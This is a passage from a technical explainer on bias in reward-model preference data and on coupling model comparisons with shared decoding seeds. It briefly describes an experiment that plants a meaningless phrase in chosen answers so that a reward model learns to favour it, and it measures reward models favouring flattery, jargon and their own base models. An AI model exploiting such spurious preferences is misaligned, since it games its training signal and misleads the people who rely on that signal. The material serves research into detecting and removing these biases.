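The result does undermine the use of a single accuracy score. On GenAI-Bench, a reward model that always picked the favoured generator would score about 74%. A model that was right on 80% of the pairs the favoured generator won and 57% of the pairs it lost would score the same, but only this second model can distinguish good videos from bad ones by the same generator. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs the favoured generator lost, or for pairs from one generator, would distinguish the two models.

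There is some evidence that VideoReward, a reward model trained on human preferences, did learn about particular generators. Li and colleagues compared how often each generator on VBench-2.0 won according to people and according to VideoReward's scores:

| Generator | In VideoReward's training data? | Win rate according to people | Win rate according to VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | Yes | 64.6% | 70.9% |
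| Sora | No | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| HunyuanVideo | No | 47.6% | 41.1% |
| CogVideo | Yes | 28.1% | 40.9% |

VideoReward overrated the two generators it had seen in training and underrated the two it hadn't. Its figure for CogVideo is close to the 44.8% of comparisons that CogVideo won in the training data. But Li and colleagues calculate that, with only four generators, such a pattern would arise by chance one time in eight. The Kling version in the test also differs from the ones in the training data.

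### Reward models and their own relatives

A reward model can favour a generator for reasons unrelated to its training labels. Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model, the base model, on preference pairs. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward model favours text from its own base model. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight generators and had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen models rank the eight answers to each prompt.

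Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own family higher than the other groups did. Malik and colleagues describe this preference as slight but statistically significant. The generators differed in quality, but that doesn't explain the result, because every reward model ranked the same answers. If Qwen's answers were simply better, all the reward models should have ranked them higher.

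Training data added to the reward models' bias towards their base models. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data, which includes answers from a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on a different collection did. The bias towards the base model remained when Malik and colleagues compared reward models with the same training data, so balancing the generators in the labels would not remove all of it. One possible reason is that a reward model misses the errors its base model tends to make, though the experiment doesn't test this.

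Choosing a reward model from a different family to avoid the lean can reduce the gains from reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu model with several reward models in turn. Its average score on a set of tasks was 54.1 before this training. The score rose to between 59.5 and 60.7 with nine reward models built on Tulu and trained on matching prompts, but only to between 54.5 and 56.4 with three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, even though these three had scored higher on RewardBench 2. Both families descend from the same Llama base model, so even a fairly close relative was a poor substitute. The experiment doesn't show why, nor does it show that the lean itself was useful.

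### From an imbalance in the data to a habit in the reward model

Liu and colleagues tested whether a reward model would learn a meaningless feature. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a random 10% of the chosen answers in their training data and none of the rejected ones. They trained two reward models on this data, a standard one and one with a remedy described below. They then sampled 8 or 64 answers to each of a set of new prompts, added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of them at random, and had each model pick the best. The phrase affected the standard model's picks more than the other model's.

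A reward model's reliance on the phrase would barely affect its ordinary accuracy. In the altered training data, the phrase identifies the winner in only one pair in ten, so a model that relied on it and guessed on the other pairs would score 55%. The effect on the selected answers can be much larger. If 5% of answers contain the phrase, a set of 64 includes at least one of them 96% of the time, so a reward model that always scored such answers highest would select one for 96% of prompts.

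The planted phrase is an extreme case because it never appeared in a rejected answer. Real imbalances are milder. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured them in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

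They then tested four reward models trained on this collection, using pairs of answers edited to differ mainly in one of five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. People judged 100 pairs per trait. For lists, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs, so the models' preference for lists may be largely legitimate. For jargon and for vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. Averaged over the five traits, having more of a trait correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

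Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the reward models turned modest imbalances in the data into stronger preferences. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A share of 54.4% would be distinguishable from chance only if about 500 or more pairs had jargon in just one answer. Three commercial language models used as judges, which were not chosen for any link to Skywork, also had strong preferences. They chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, so the imbalances in Skywork can't be the only source of such preferences.

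### Matching and balancing the sources

The most direct control is to generate both answers in a pair with the same model and settings. In the invented example, the bulleted answer would then win half the time. Doing this for half of the pairs removes less than half of the bias, lowering the bulleted answer's win rate from 70.4% to 63.9%, because two answers from different models differ in their use of bullet points about twice as often as two from the same model.

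The price is more close pairs, whose labels depend more on order and chance, as described earlier.

Malik and colleagues used this control in their test of instruction-following. Each question has one answer that obeys a constraint, such as avoiding a certain letter, and three that don't, all from the same model. If the answers came from different models, a poor answer that obeyed the constraint might be compared with an excellent one that didn't, and it would be unclear which should win. For factual questions, they compared sets of answers from a single model with sets from a random mixture of models. Neither version was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. Mixing generators therefore need not distort a test if each generator can supply both correct and incorrect answers.

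The system prompt made more difference. Some of the wrong answers about facts were ordinary mistakes, and others came from models with a system prompt telling them to make subtle errors. Reward models rejected the ordinary mistakes less reliably. Malik and colleagues suggest that reward models are good at detecting induced errors, but the system prompt might also have changed the writing in other ways. A team could check this by comparing the scores of accurate answers written with and without that prompt. If the answers written with it still scored lower, the reward models would be responding to something other than the errors.

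Video generators start from random noise and remove it in a series of steps. To isolate the effect of the number of steps, Li and colleagues made each video twice with the same generator, prompt and seed, once with 50 steps and once with 8. Human raters preferred the 50-step version in 84% of 45 pairs, so this one setting can determine as many labels as the choice of generator. When the second version had 16 steps instead of 8, eight of the nine reward models were 7.4 to 14.2 points less accurate at telling the two versions apart.

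The same design would work for text. To test temperature, a team would keep the model, prompt and length limit fixed, write one answer at 0.3 and the other at 1.0, and measure how far the judges' choices are from an even split. To test length limits, the team would vary only the limit.

It is safer to balance the sources before anyone judges the pairs than to rebalance the data afterward. Discarding some of the strong model's wins until each model appears equally often among the chosen and the rejected answers can overcorrect, because the remaining labels imply that the two models are equally good, although the strong one is more accurate. A reward model that rewards accuracy could fit those labels only by penalizing something else about the strong model, such as its bullet points.

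A team that recorded its generators and settings can also repeat Li and colleagues' test on its own data. The team trains a simple program to predict the preferred response from the metadata alone (model, temperature, length limit and system prompt) and measures its accuracy on held-out pairs. Comparing this program with one trained only on which models wrote the responses shows how much the settings add. Accuracy near 50% means that the recorded metadata do little to predict preferences. High accuracy doesn't prove that the reward model relies on the same patterns, but it shows which pairs to examine.

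### Pairs that differ in one attribute

Edited pairs control more than matched pairs do, because the researcher chooses how the two items differ. Li and colleagues built 8,000 pairs of videos by making eight kinds of change, such as putting segments of a clip in the wrong order or changing one attribute in the prompt. They required that people notice the change, that it affect nothing else, and that the altered video still look like something a generator might produce. Three of the eight kinds replace the generator and deliberately drop the requirement that nothing else change.

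These pairs revealed a failure that ordinary benchmarks had missed. PickScore, a reward model that scores frames independently, preferred a stronger generator's video to a weaker one's in 89.6% of one set of pairs. When the two videos differed only in the order of their segments, it picked the correct one 45.0% of the time. The best reward model was right on 60.8% of those pairs, and people were right on all of them. GenAI-Bench ranked the nine reward models in the same order as the first test, but its ranking was almost unrelated to their ranking on the second.

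It is hard to change only one trait of a video. One kind of edit kept some of a clip's frames and regenerated the motion between them. Raters then compared the visual quality of the original and edited versions. Among pairs where they had a preference, they chose the original in 17 of 20 when they watched whole videos, but in none of 17 when they compared single frames. The unnatural motion had apparently made the videos look worse overall. Labels can therefore mix several traits even when the instructions ask about only one.

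Edited pairs can also serve as training data, though they cover only the traits that someone has thought to edit. Li and colleagues trained a reward model on 160,000 edited pairs, without human preference labels, and compared it with VideoReward, which has the same base model. Their model was 3.8 points more accurate on VBench-2.0 and 1.7 to 5.2 points less accurate on three other benchmarks. People preferred videos from a generator trained with their model in 56.2% of 240 comparisons.

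The remedy in the planted-phrase experiment doesn't require naming the trait. Liu and colleagues added pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to a different prompt, and pairs of two off-topic answers, labelled as ties. For each original pair, a chosen answer beats an off-topic answer in four new pairs, and a chosen answer from another prompt loses in four more. Before filtering, the phrase would therefore mark the winner in about five cases out of nine instead of every time. Average accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier test, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

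A program that edits text answers is itself a generator and may leave its own traces. To control for this in their test pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite each answer twice, first to add the trait and then to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so both had been through the rewriter.

The training pairs, which were meant to teach reward models to ignore the five traits, lack this protection. GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answer in each pair, adding a trait. After training on these pairs, the models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, but it rose slightly for lists and flattery. Any habit of GPT-4o's writing also marks the rejected answer, so a reward model could learn to score that habit lower. The test pairs would not reveal this, because a rewriter produced both answers. Having GPT-4o rewrite the chosen answer too,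 without adding the trait, would remove the difference.

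## What does fixing the decoding seed control?

Models pick tokens at random, so two outputs can differ by chance even when their generators have the same settings. The decoding seed determines these random draws. If a team runs two versions of a model with the same seed, both use the same draws, so a difference between their outputs is better evidence of a difference between the versions.

### Sampling as noise added to scores

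At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The Gumbel-max method is one way to draw a token with exactly those probabilities. The program takes the logarithm of each token's probability, adds a separate random number to each, and picks the token with the highest total:

token = the t with the largest log(p_t) + u_t

Here p_t is the probability of token t, and u_t is its noise, a random number from the standard Gumbel distribution. A program can generate u_t by drawing v uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculating −log(−log v). The noise is the only source of randomness, so once it is fixed, the probabilities determine which token is chosen.

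In the following invented example, three models use the same noise to choose the next word:

| Token | Noise | Model 1: probability, total | Model 2: probability, total | Model 3: probability, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.10 | 50%, −0.59 | 40%, −0.82 | 70%, −0.26 |
| good | 0.90 | 30%, −0.30 | 45%, 0.10 | 20%, −0.71 |
| fine | 0.20 | 20%, −1.41 | 15%, −1.70 | 10%, −2.10 |

Models 1 and 2 pick "good". Model 3 picks "great", because its preference for that word is strong enough to outweigh the noise.

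Corvelo Benz and colleagues call this reuse of noise "coupled generation". Both models receive the same noise for the same token at the same position, so they pick the same token whenever they assign the same probabilities. This can be done by running both models with the same seed, which requires no extra computation. Each model still produces every possible response as often as before, but the shared noise changes which responses are paired with each other.

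Gumbel-max sampling is well suited to coupling because it has a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose model 1 picks a token, and the ratio of model 2's probability to model 1's is at least as high for that token as for any other. Given the same random numbers, model 2 then picks that token too. A simpler sampler lacks this property. It lays the tokens end to end on a scale from 0 to 1, with lengths equal to their probabilities, and picks the one where a random number falls. If tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, and the random number is 0.59, the sampler picks B, which covers the range from 0.30 to 0.60. With a second model's probabilities of 20%, 35% and 45%, it picks C, although the ratio is higher for B (35/30) than for C (45/40). Corvelo Benz and colleagues cite evidence that sharing random numbers makes the outputs of similar models more alike with either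 sampler, but they expect a smaller benefit from samplers without counterfactual stability.

### Which pairs can share a seed?

Two samples from one model with the same prompt, settings and seed should be identical, so a judge would have nothing to compare. Much preference data consists of pairs of samples from the model that the team is training, and the two samples in each pair need different seeds. Recording the seeds may let the team regenerate the texts later, but it doesn't make the comparison fairer.

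Coupling makes sense for pairs that differ by a deliberate change, such as a new model version, a revised system prompt or a different temperature. With shared noise, the two texts stay the same until the change alters a choice. For example, sampling at temperature 0.3 divides the logarithms by 0.3 before adding the noise, so with the noise in the table, model 1 picks "good" at temperature 1 and "great" at 0.3.

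A coupled pair therefore resembles the edited pairs of the previous section, but no one has to write the edit. The drawback, as with other closely matched pairs, is that its label depends more on order and chance.

### When shared noise reduces error

Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, trace it to simulations in the 1950s. It rests on an identity for the variance of a difference between two outcomes, X and Y:

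Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2·Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if X and Y tend to be high or low together. It is zero if their noise is independent. A positive covariance makes the difference X − Y less variable.

Suppose an old model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and a new one 70% of the time. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, the variances of their scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With independent noise, the difference between the scores therefore has a variance of 0.45. With shared Gumbel noise, the new model is right whenever the old one is, so the difference is 1 on 10% of draws and 0 on the rest, which gives a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The average difference is still 10 percentage points, but estimating it with the same precision takes a fifth as many samples.

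The relevant covariance is the one within a single prompt. Teams normally give both models the same prompts, so the effect of some prompts being hard for both models cancels with or without a shared seed. Corvelo Benz and colleagues don't make this distinction when they state their version of the identity, but their later proofs and their measurements work prompt by prompt.

They prove that coupling helps on questions with two possible one-token answers if the sampler has the stability property and neither model is certain of its answer. They also prove that it helps on questions with one correct token among many if the two models' probabilities are close enough. They expect the largest gains between closely related models, such as a model and a compressed copy of it.

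If two outcomes have equal variances and a correlation of ρ, r runs with shared seeds estimate the difference between them about as precisely as r / (1 − ρ) independent runs (Sharma, 2025, *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*). Sharma compared tax policies with and without a universal basic income in an economic simulator, using 22 shared seeds. Under one training objective, the basic income lowered a standard measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027 when the analysis used the pairing, and from −0.097 to 0.018 when it treated the runs as independent.

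If the two scores are uncorrelated, sharing seeds doesn't change the variance of their difference, and if they are negatively correlated, sharing seeds increases it. Negative correlation can occur in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, and a team tests whether swapping the contents of options A and B changes that. Noise that favours the letter A helps the model in one version and hurts it in the other. The difference between the two scores has a variance of 0.42 with independent noise and 0.60 with shared noise. A fixed judge seed causes the same problem when a judge sees a pair in both orders.

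### Savings on benchmarks

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested coupling on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that the models answered with a single letter. They ran each question with ten seeds. On college computer science questions, coupling required 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference between Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to within about 3.4 percentage points. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models. These reductions correspond to correlations of about 0.4 and 0.75 under Sharma's rule.

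Many pairs of models gained little or nothing from coupling. Among eight models from the Qwen family, it reduced the number of samples by at least 10% for about 40% of the pairs on the computer science questions, 61% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 32% on HumanEval (programming problems). HumanEval requires the longest answers, which may be why the fewest pairs benefited there, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

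The clearest gains come from a task that hardly needs sampling. If the answer is a single letter, a team can read its probability directly from the model and avoid sampling noise, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge for questions with two possible answers. Preference data usually involves much longer responses, and there are too many possible ones to list.

### More ties and a different ranking

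In a second experiment, six Llama models answered 500 questions that people had asked chatbots, with ten seeds per question. GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. Three of the models were versions of the 8-billion-parameter model compressed by storing each parameter in fewer bits. One used 8 bits per parameter, and the other two, made by different methods, used 4.

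Coupling increased the number of ties. The 8-bit version's ties with the original model rose by 24%, and its ties with the two 4-bit versions rose by 11% and 15%. This would be expected if near-identical models with the same noise often write near-identical answers. The next table shows each model's average win rate against the other five, counting a tie as a win for neither model.

| Model | Win rate, coupled | Win rate, independent |
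|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 36.7% | 38.6% |
| 8-bit version | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| 4-bit version (bitsandbytes) | 33.4% | 34.6% |
| 4-bit version (AWQ) | 31.6% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3B | 27.9% | 28.3% |
| Llama 1B | 16.5% | 16.6% |

The researchers could not distinguish the original model from its 8-bit version with independent noise, and ranked both first. With coupling, the original alone ranked first. The other four models kept their order.

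The change at the top is less certain than the published margins of error, about 0.2 percentage points, suggest. A simple calculation that treats all 25,000 comparisons behind each average (500 questions, ten seeds and five opponents) as independent gives a margin of about 0.6 points. The paper also doesn't mention swapping the order of the answers. If the original model's answers usually came first, an order effect in GPT-4o could have contributed to the one-point gap between two nearly identical models.

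### Three models, two rankings

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also show that the two methods can disagree even with unlimited data. In their example, three models answer two prompts, q and q′, that are equally common. Each prompt has one good answer and one bad one, and a judge always prefers the good one.

The models' win rates follow from their chances of giving the good answer. On prompt q, m3 gives the good answer 50% of the time and m1 gives it 40% of the time. With independent noise, m3 beats m1 when only m3 gives the good answer, which happens on 0.50 × 0.60 = 30% of draws. m1 beats m3 on 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%. With coupling, m3 gives the good answer whenever m1 does, so m3 wins on 50% − 40% = 10% of draws and m1 never wins. The table averages these rates over both prompts and both opponents.

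| Model | Good answers to q | Good answers to q′ | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled | Score if a tie counts as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 40% | 100% | 15.45% | 5.25% | 50.38% |
| m2 | 48% | 90% | 15.68% | 2.25% | 49.63% |
| m3 | 50% | 89% | 16.23% | 3.00% | 50.00% |

The models rank m3, m2, m1 under independent noise and m1, m3, m2 under coupled noise. The independent win rates include many lucky wins, especially on q, where all three models are unreliable. m3 gets the most of these wins because it is the best model on q. Coupling removes the lucky wins, and m1 then leads because of its perfect record on q′.

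The independent win rate is the chance that a fresh answer from one model beats a fresh answer from another, as when a person compares two chatbots side by side. The coupled win rate is the chance that replacing one model with the other would improve the answer if the random draws stayed the same.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that a model's advantage in existing evaluations may not be genuine, because chance in generation can confound it. But wins due to chance are part of how the models behave in use, so coupling doesn't correct an error in the independent rate. The coupled rate also depends on the sampler. Two samplers can give each model the same output probabilities but pair the models' answers differently, which can change the coupled rate but not the independent one. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also caution that counterfactual stability may not always be an appropriate assumption.

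In this example, the disagreement exists only because the win rate ignores ties. For any single prompt of this kind, a model's wins minus its losses are the same under both methods, as the paper points out. If a tie counts as half a win, both methods therefore give the scores in the last column and rank the models m1, m3, m2, the same order as by average share of good answers. Counting ties this way in the Llama experiment would show how much of the change in ranking came from the extra ties.

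With more than two levels of quality, even this count can depend on the pairing. Suppose that on three equally likely draws, one model writes answers of quality 1, 2 and 3, and another writes answers of quality 2, 3 and 1. The models win equally often if their noise is independent, but the second wins two draws out of three if it is coupled, even though their answers are equally good overall.

### After the first different token

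Coupling weakens once the two texts differ, because each model then continues from a different text and their next-token probabilities can differ widely even if the models are nearly identical. The chance that two texts are still identical falls quickly with length. If two models pick different tokens on 0.5% of steps, 61% of their text pairs are still identical after 100 tokens and 22% after 300. If they differ on 2% of steps, the figures are 13% and 0.2%. Corvelo Benz and colleagues instructed the models to keep their answers short, which probably helped to preserve the coupling.

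Klein and colleagues describe the same problem in disease simulations. Most such programs take all their random numbers from a single sequence. If a vaccine prevents one infection in the simulation, the numbers for that person's illness go to other decisions instead. From then on, the simulations with and without the vaccine can give unrelated results for people the vaccine never affected. Klein and colleagues solved this by giving each kind of decision its own sequence and each simulated person a fixed place in it. For some applications, this reduced the number of simulations needed more than tenfold.

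Text has no obvious equivalent of a simulated person. Coupled generation matches noise by position, so the fortieth token of one answer gets the same noise as the fortieth token of the other. If one answer has an extra word near the start, a sentence that appears later in both answers gets different noise in each.

### Different vocabularies and too few seeds

Shared noise also requires a shared vocabulary, because each random number belongs to a particular token. One model may treat "unbelievable" as a single token, while another splits it in two. When vocabularies differed slightly within a model family, Corvelo Benz and colleagues could give the missing tokens a probability of zero. For unrelated models, they suggest converting both into models that write one character at a time, but the conversion relies on approximations that might change how the models compare.

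Coupling also requires control over the sampler or access to the model's probabilities. Sending the same seed to two companies' services doesn't couple their models, because the seed can produce different random draws in each.

A single seed also gives only one draw of the noise, however many prompts a team runs with it. If a model has a 60% chance of answering "yes" to each of 500 questions, and the team resets the random number generator to the same seed for each question, the model will answer "yes" to all 500 or to none, because the same noise applies every time. It is better to use a new seed for each prompt, shared by the two models, and to run at least some of the prompts with several seeds.

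### The same seed can give a different text

A seed fixes the random noise used in sampling but not the token probabilities that the program combines with it. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total and therefore the probabilities. This can change a token, and the rest of the text can then change too. If rounding shifts the log-odds between two equally likely tokens by 0.01, the sampled token changes about once in 400 draws. In a response with 100 such choices, the chance that at least one changes is 22%.

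*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that Thinking Machines Lab traces much of the variation between repeated runs to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which it adds numbers. A response can therefore depend on how busy the server was. Another common explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) runs many calculations at once and finishes them in an unpredictable order, but the lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

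LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) measured the effect in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. In 50 trials with Qwen3-8B, a single prompt in batches of different sizes produced three or four different outputs. In the worst case, a long prompt in mixed batches produced 18. A mode that keeps the order of additions fixed produced one output in every test, but took 34% longer on average with the two fastest setups.

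The same update lets users set a seed for each request. The program calculates the Gumbel noise from that seed because PyTorch's standard sampling function isn't repeatable when requests share a batch. A team that wants to couple two models on a shared server needs both features.

Changing the hardware can also change the output, even when the model always chooses the most likely token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models this way in 12 configurations that differed in GPU type, GPU count and batch size, according to a summary by Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. On 30 competition mathematics problems, accuracy varied by up to 9%, or about three problems. The outputs of models that reason at length diverged on almost every problem,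 within about the first 100 tokens.

Cooper and colleagues wrote replacement routines for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's computation. In their tests, the routines gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPUs. The researchers also found that some divergence came from the current date, which one Llama model's standard prompt template includes. When their experiments ran past midnight, the models received different prompts, which looked like a hardware effect and raised the measured divergence by up to 37.6%. A team should therefore store the full text of each prompt along with the seed.

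These failures make coupling less effective, but they don't necessarily favour either model if both run under the same conditions. To check whether a seed makes output reproducible, a team can run each model twice with the same seed and count how often the two texts are identical. If a model often fails to reproduce its own text, sharing its seed with another model will do little to couple their outputs.

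### Images from the same starting noise

Fixing the seed controls randomness more cleanly in image generators than in text generators. Like the video generators in the previous section, many image generators turn random noise into a picture step by step. If the sampler adds no more noise along the way, all the randomness enters at the start, before the outputs of two versions of the generator can diverge. The image also has a fixed size, so it has no equivalent of an extra word that shifts the rest of a text.

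*Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (Esmati, Hyung and colleagues, 2026) uses shared seeds to show the effect of changing guidance, a setting that makes the image follow the prompt more closely. Standard guidance at high strength can produce oversaturated colours and invented details. The paper shows images made with the standard method above images made with a new method, using the same prompts and seeds. Each pair starts from the same noise, so a viewer doesn't have to guess whether one image looks better because of a luckier starting point.

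Two images generated from the same starting noise can differ in more than the setting under study, because a small early difference can grow, as it does in text. Some seeds also suit one method better than the other, so a few paired examples can mislead if the researchers choose them for effect. For their main measurements, Esmati and colleagues generated 5,000 images per method and repeated this with five seeds. With Stable Diffusion 3, the standard method scored 32.62 and the new method 30.40 on a measure of how far the images differ from real photographs, where lower is better. The scores typically varied between seeds by less than 0.2, so chance in the starting noise is unlikely to explain the gap.

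Thirty people also compared images for 30 prompts. In the overall comparison, they preferred the new method in 60% of cases and the standard method in 10%, and called the rest ties. Judges in such a study still see one image in each slot, so shared seeds don't replace counterbalancing.

### Dividing 1,200 labels between prompts, seeds, orders and repeats

A fully crossed design would generate each pair with several seeds, show each pair in both orders, and ask the judge more than once in each order. The extra labels this requires would leave fewer for new prompts.

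Suppose a team wants to know how often judges prefer responses written with a new system prompt to responses written with the old one, and has a budget of 1,200 labels. A label is 1 if the new prompt's response wins and 0 if it loses. In this invented case, the variance of a label has four parts:

- 0.04 from prompts, because the new system prompt suits some questions better than others
- 0.06 from generation, the luck of the particular texts
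- 0.10 from the judge, who may answer differently when shown the same pair again
- 0.03 from order, which corresponds to a swing of about 35 percentage points, close to that in the running example

If every pair appears equally often in both orders, the order part cancels. With n prompts, g seeds per prompt and L labels in total, the standard error (the typical error in the estimated win rate) is

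standard error = √(0.04/n + 0.06/(n·g) + 0.10/L)

If each prompt gets only one label, with its two responses shown in random order, then n = L and the variance from order remains, so the standard error is √(0.23/L).

| Design | Standard error | What the labels can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, 1 seed, 2 orders, 2 repeats | 0.020 | Luck in generation and differences between prompts |
| 300 prompts, 2 seeds, 2 orders, 1 repeat | 0.018 | The judge's randomness and order effects peculiar to one pair |
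| 150 prompts, 2 seeds, 2 orders, 2 repeats | 0.023 | None of the four parts |
| 1,200 prompts, 1 label each in random order | 0.014 | All four parts, apart from the average order effect |

The last design gives the most precise answer, even though it doesn't cancel the order effect within a pair. Two labels on the same prompt share that prompt's peculiarities, so a label on a new prompt adds more information than a second label on the same one. The last design therefore saves labels, but it needs 2,400 responses while the first needs only 600, which matters if responses are expensive to generate, as with long videos.

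A shared seed would reduce only the generation part. If it cut that part from 0.06 to 0.03, the standard error of the last design would fall from 0.014 to 0.013. The reduction may be even smaller, because coupled responses are more alike and the judge may be less consistent about them. If the team ignores ties, coupling can also change the win rate it is estimating.

With one label per prompt, the first-slot win rate is all the team can learn about order, and that average doesn't show which labels the order decided. A 64% win rate for the new system prompt could mean that the judge slightly prefers most of its responses, or that the prompt is much better for some questions and worse for others. The team also can't tell from these labels whether a more consistent judge or more samples per prompt would improve the next study.

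A compromise is to judge most prompts once and use the full design on the rest. The team could spend 800 labels on 800 prompts and the other 400 on 50 more prompts, each with two seeds, two orders and two repeats. Weighting the two parts by their precision gives a standard error of 0.016, lower than in any of the three designs that use both orders throughout. The 50 prompts would give only rough estimates of the four variances, but they would show which is largest if the variances differ a lot.
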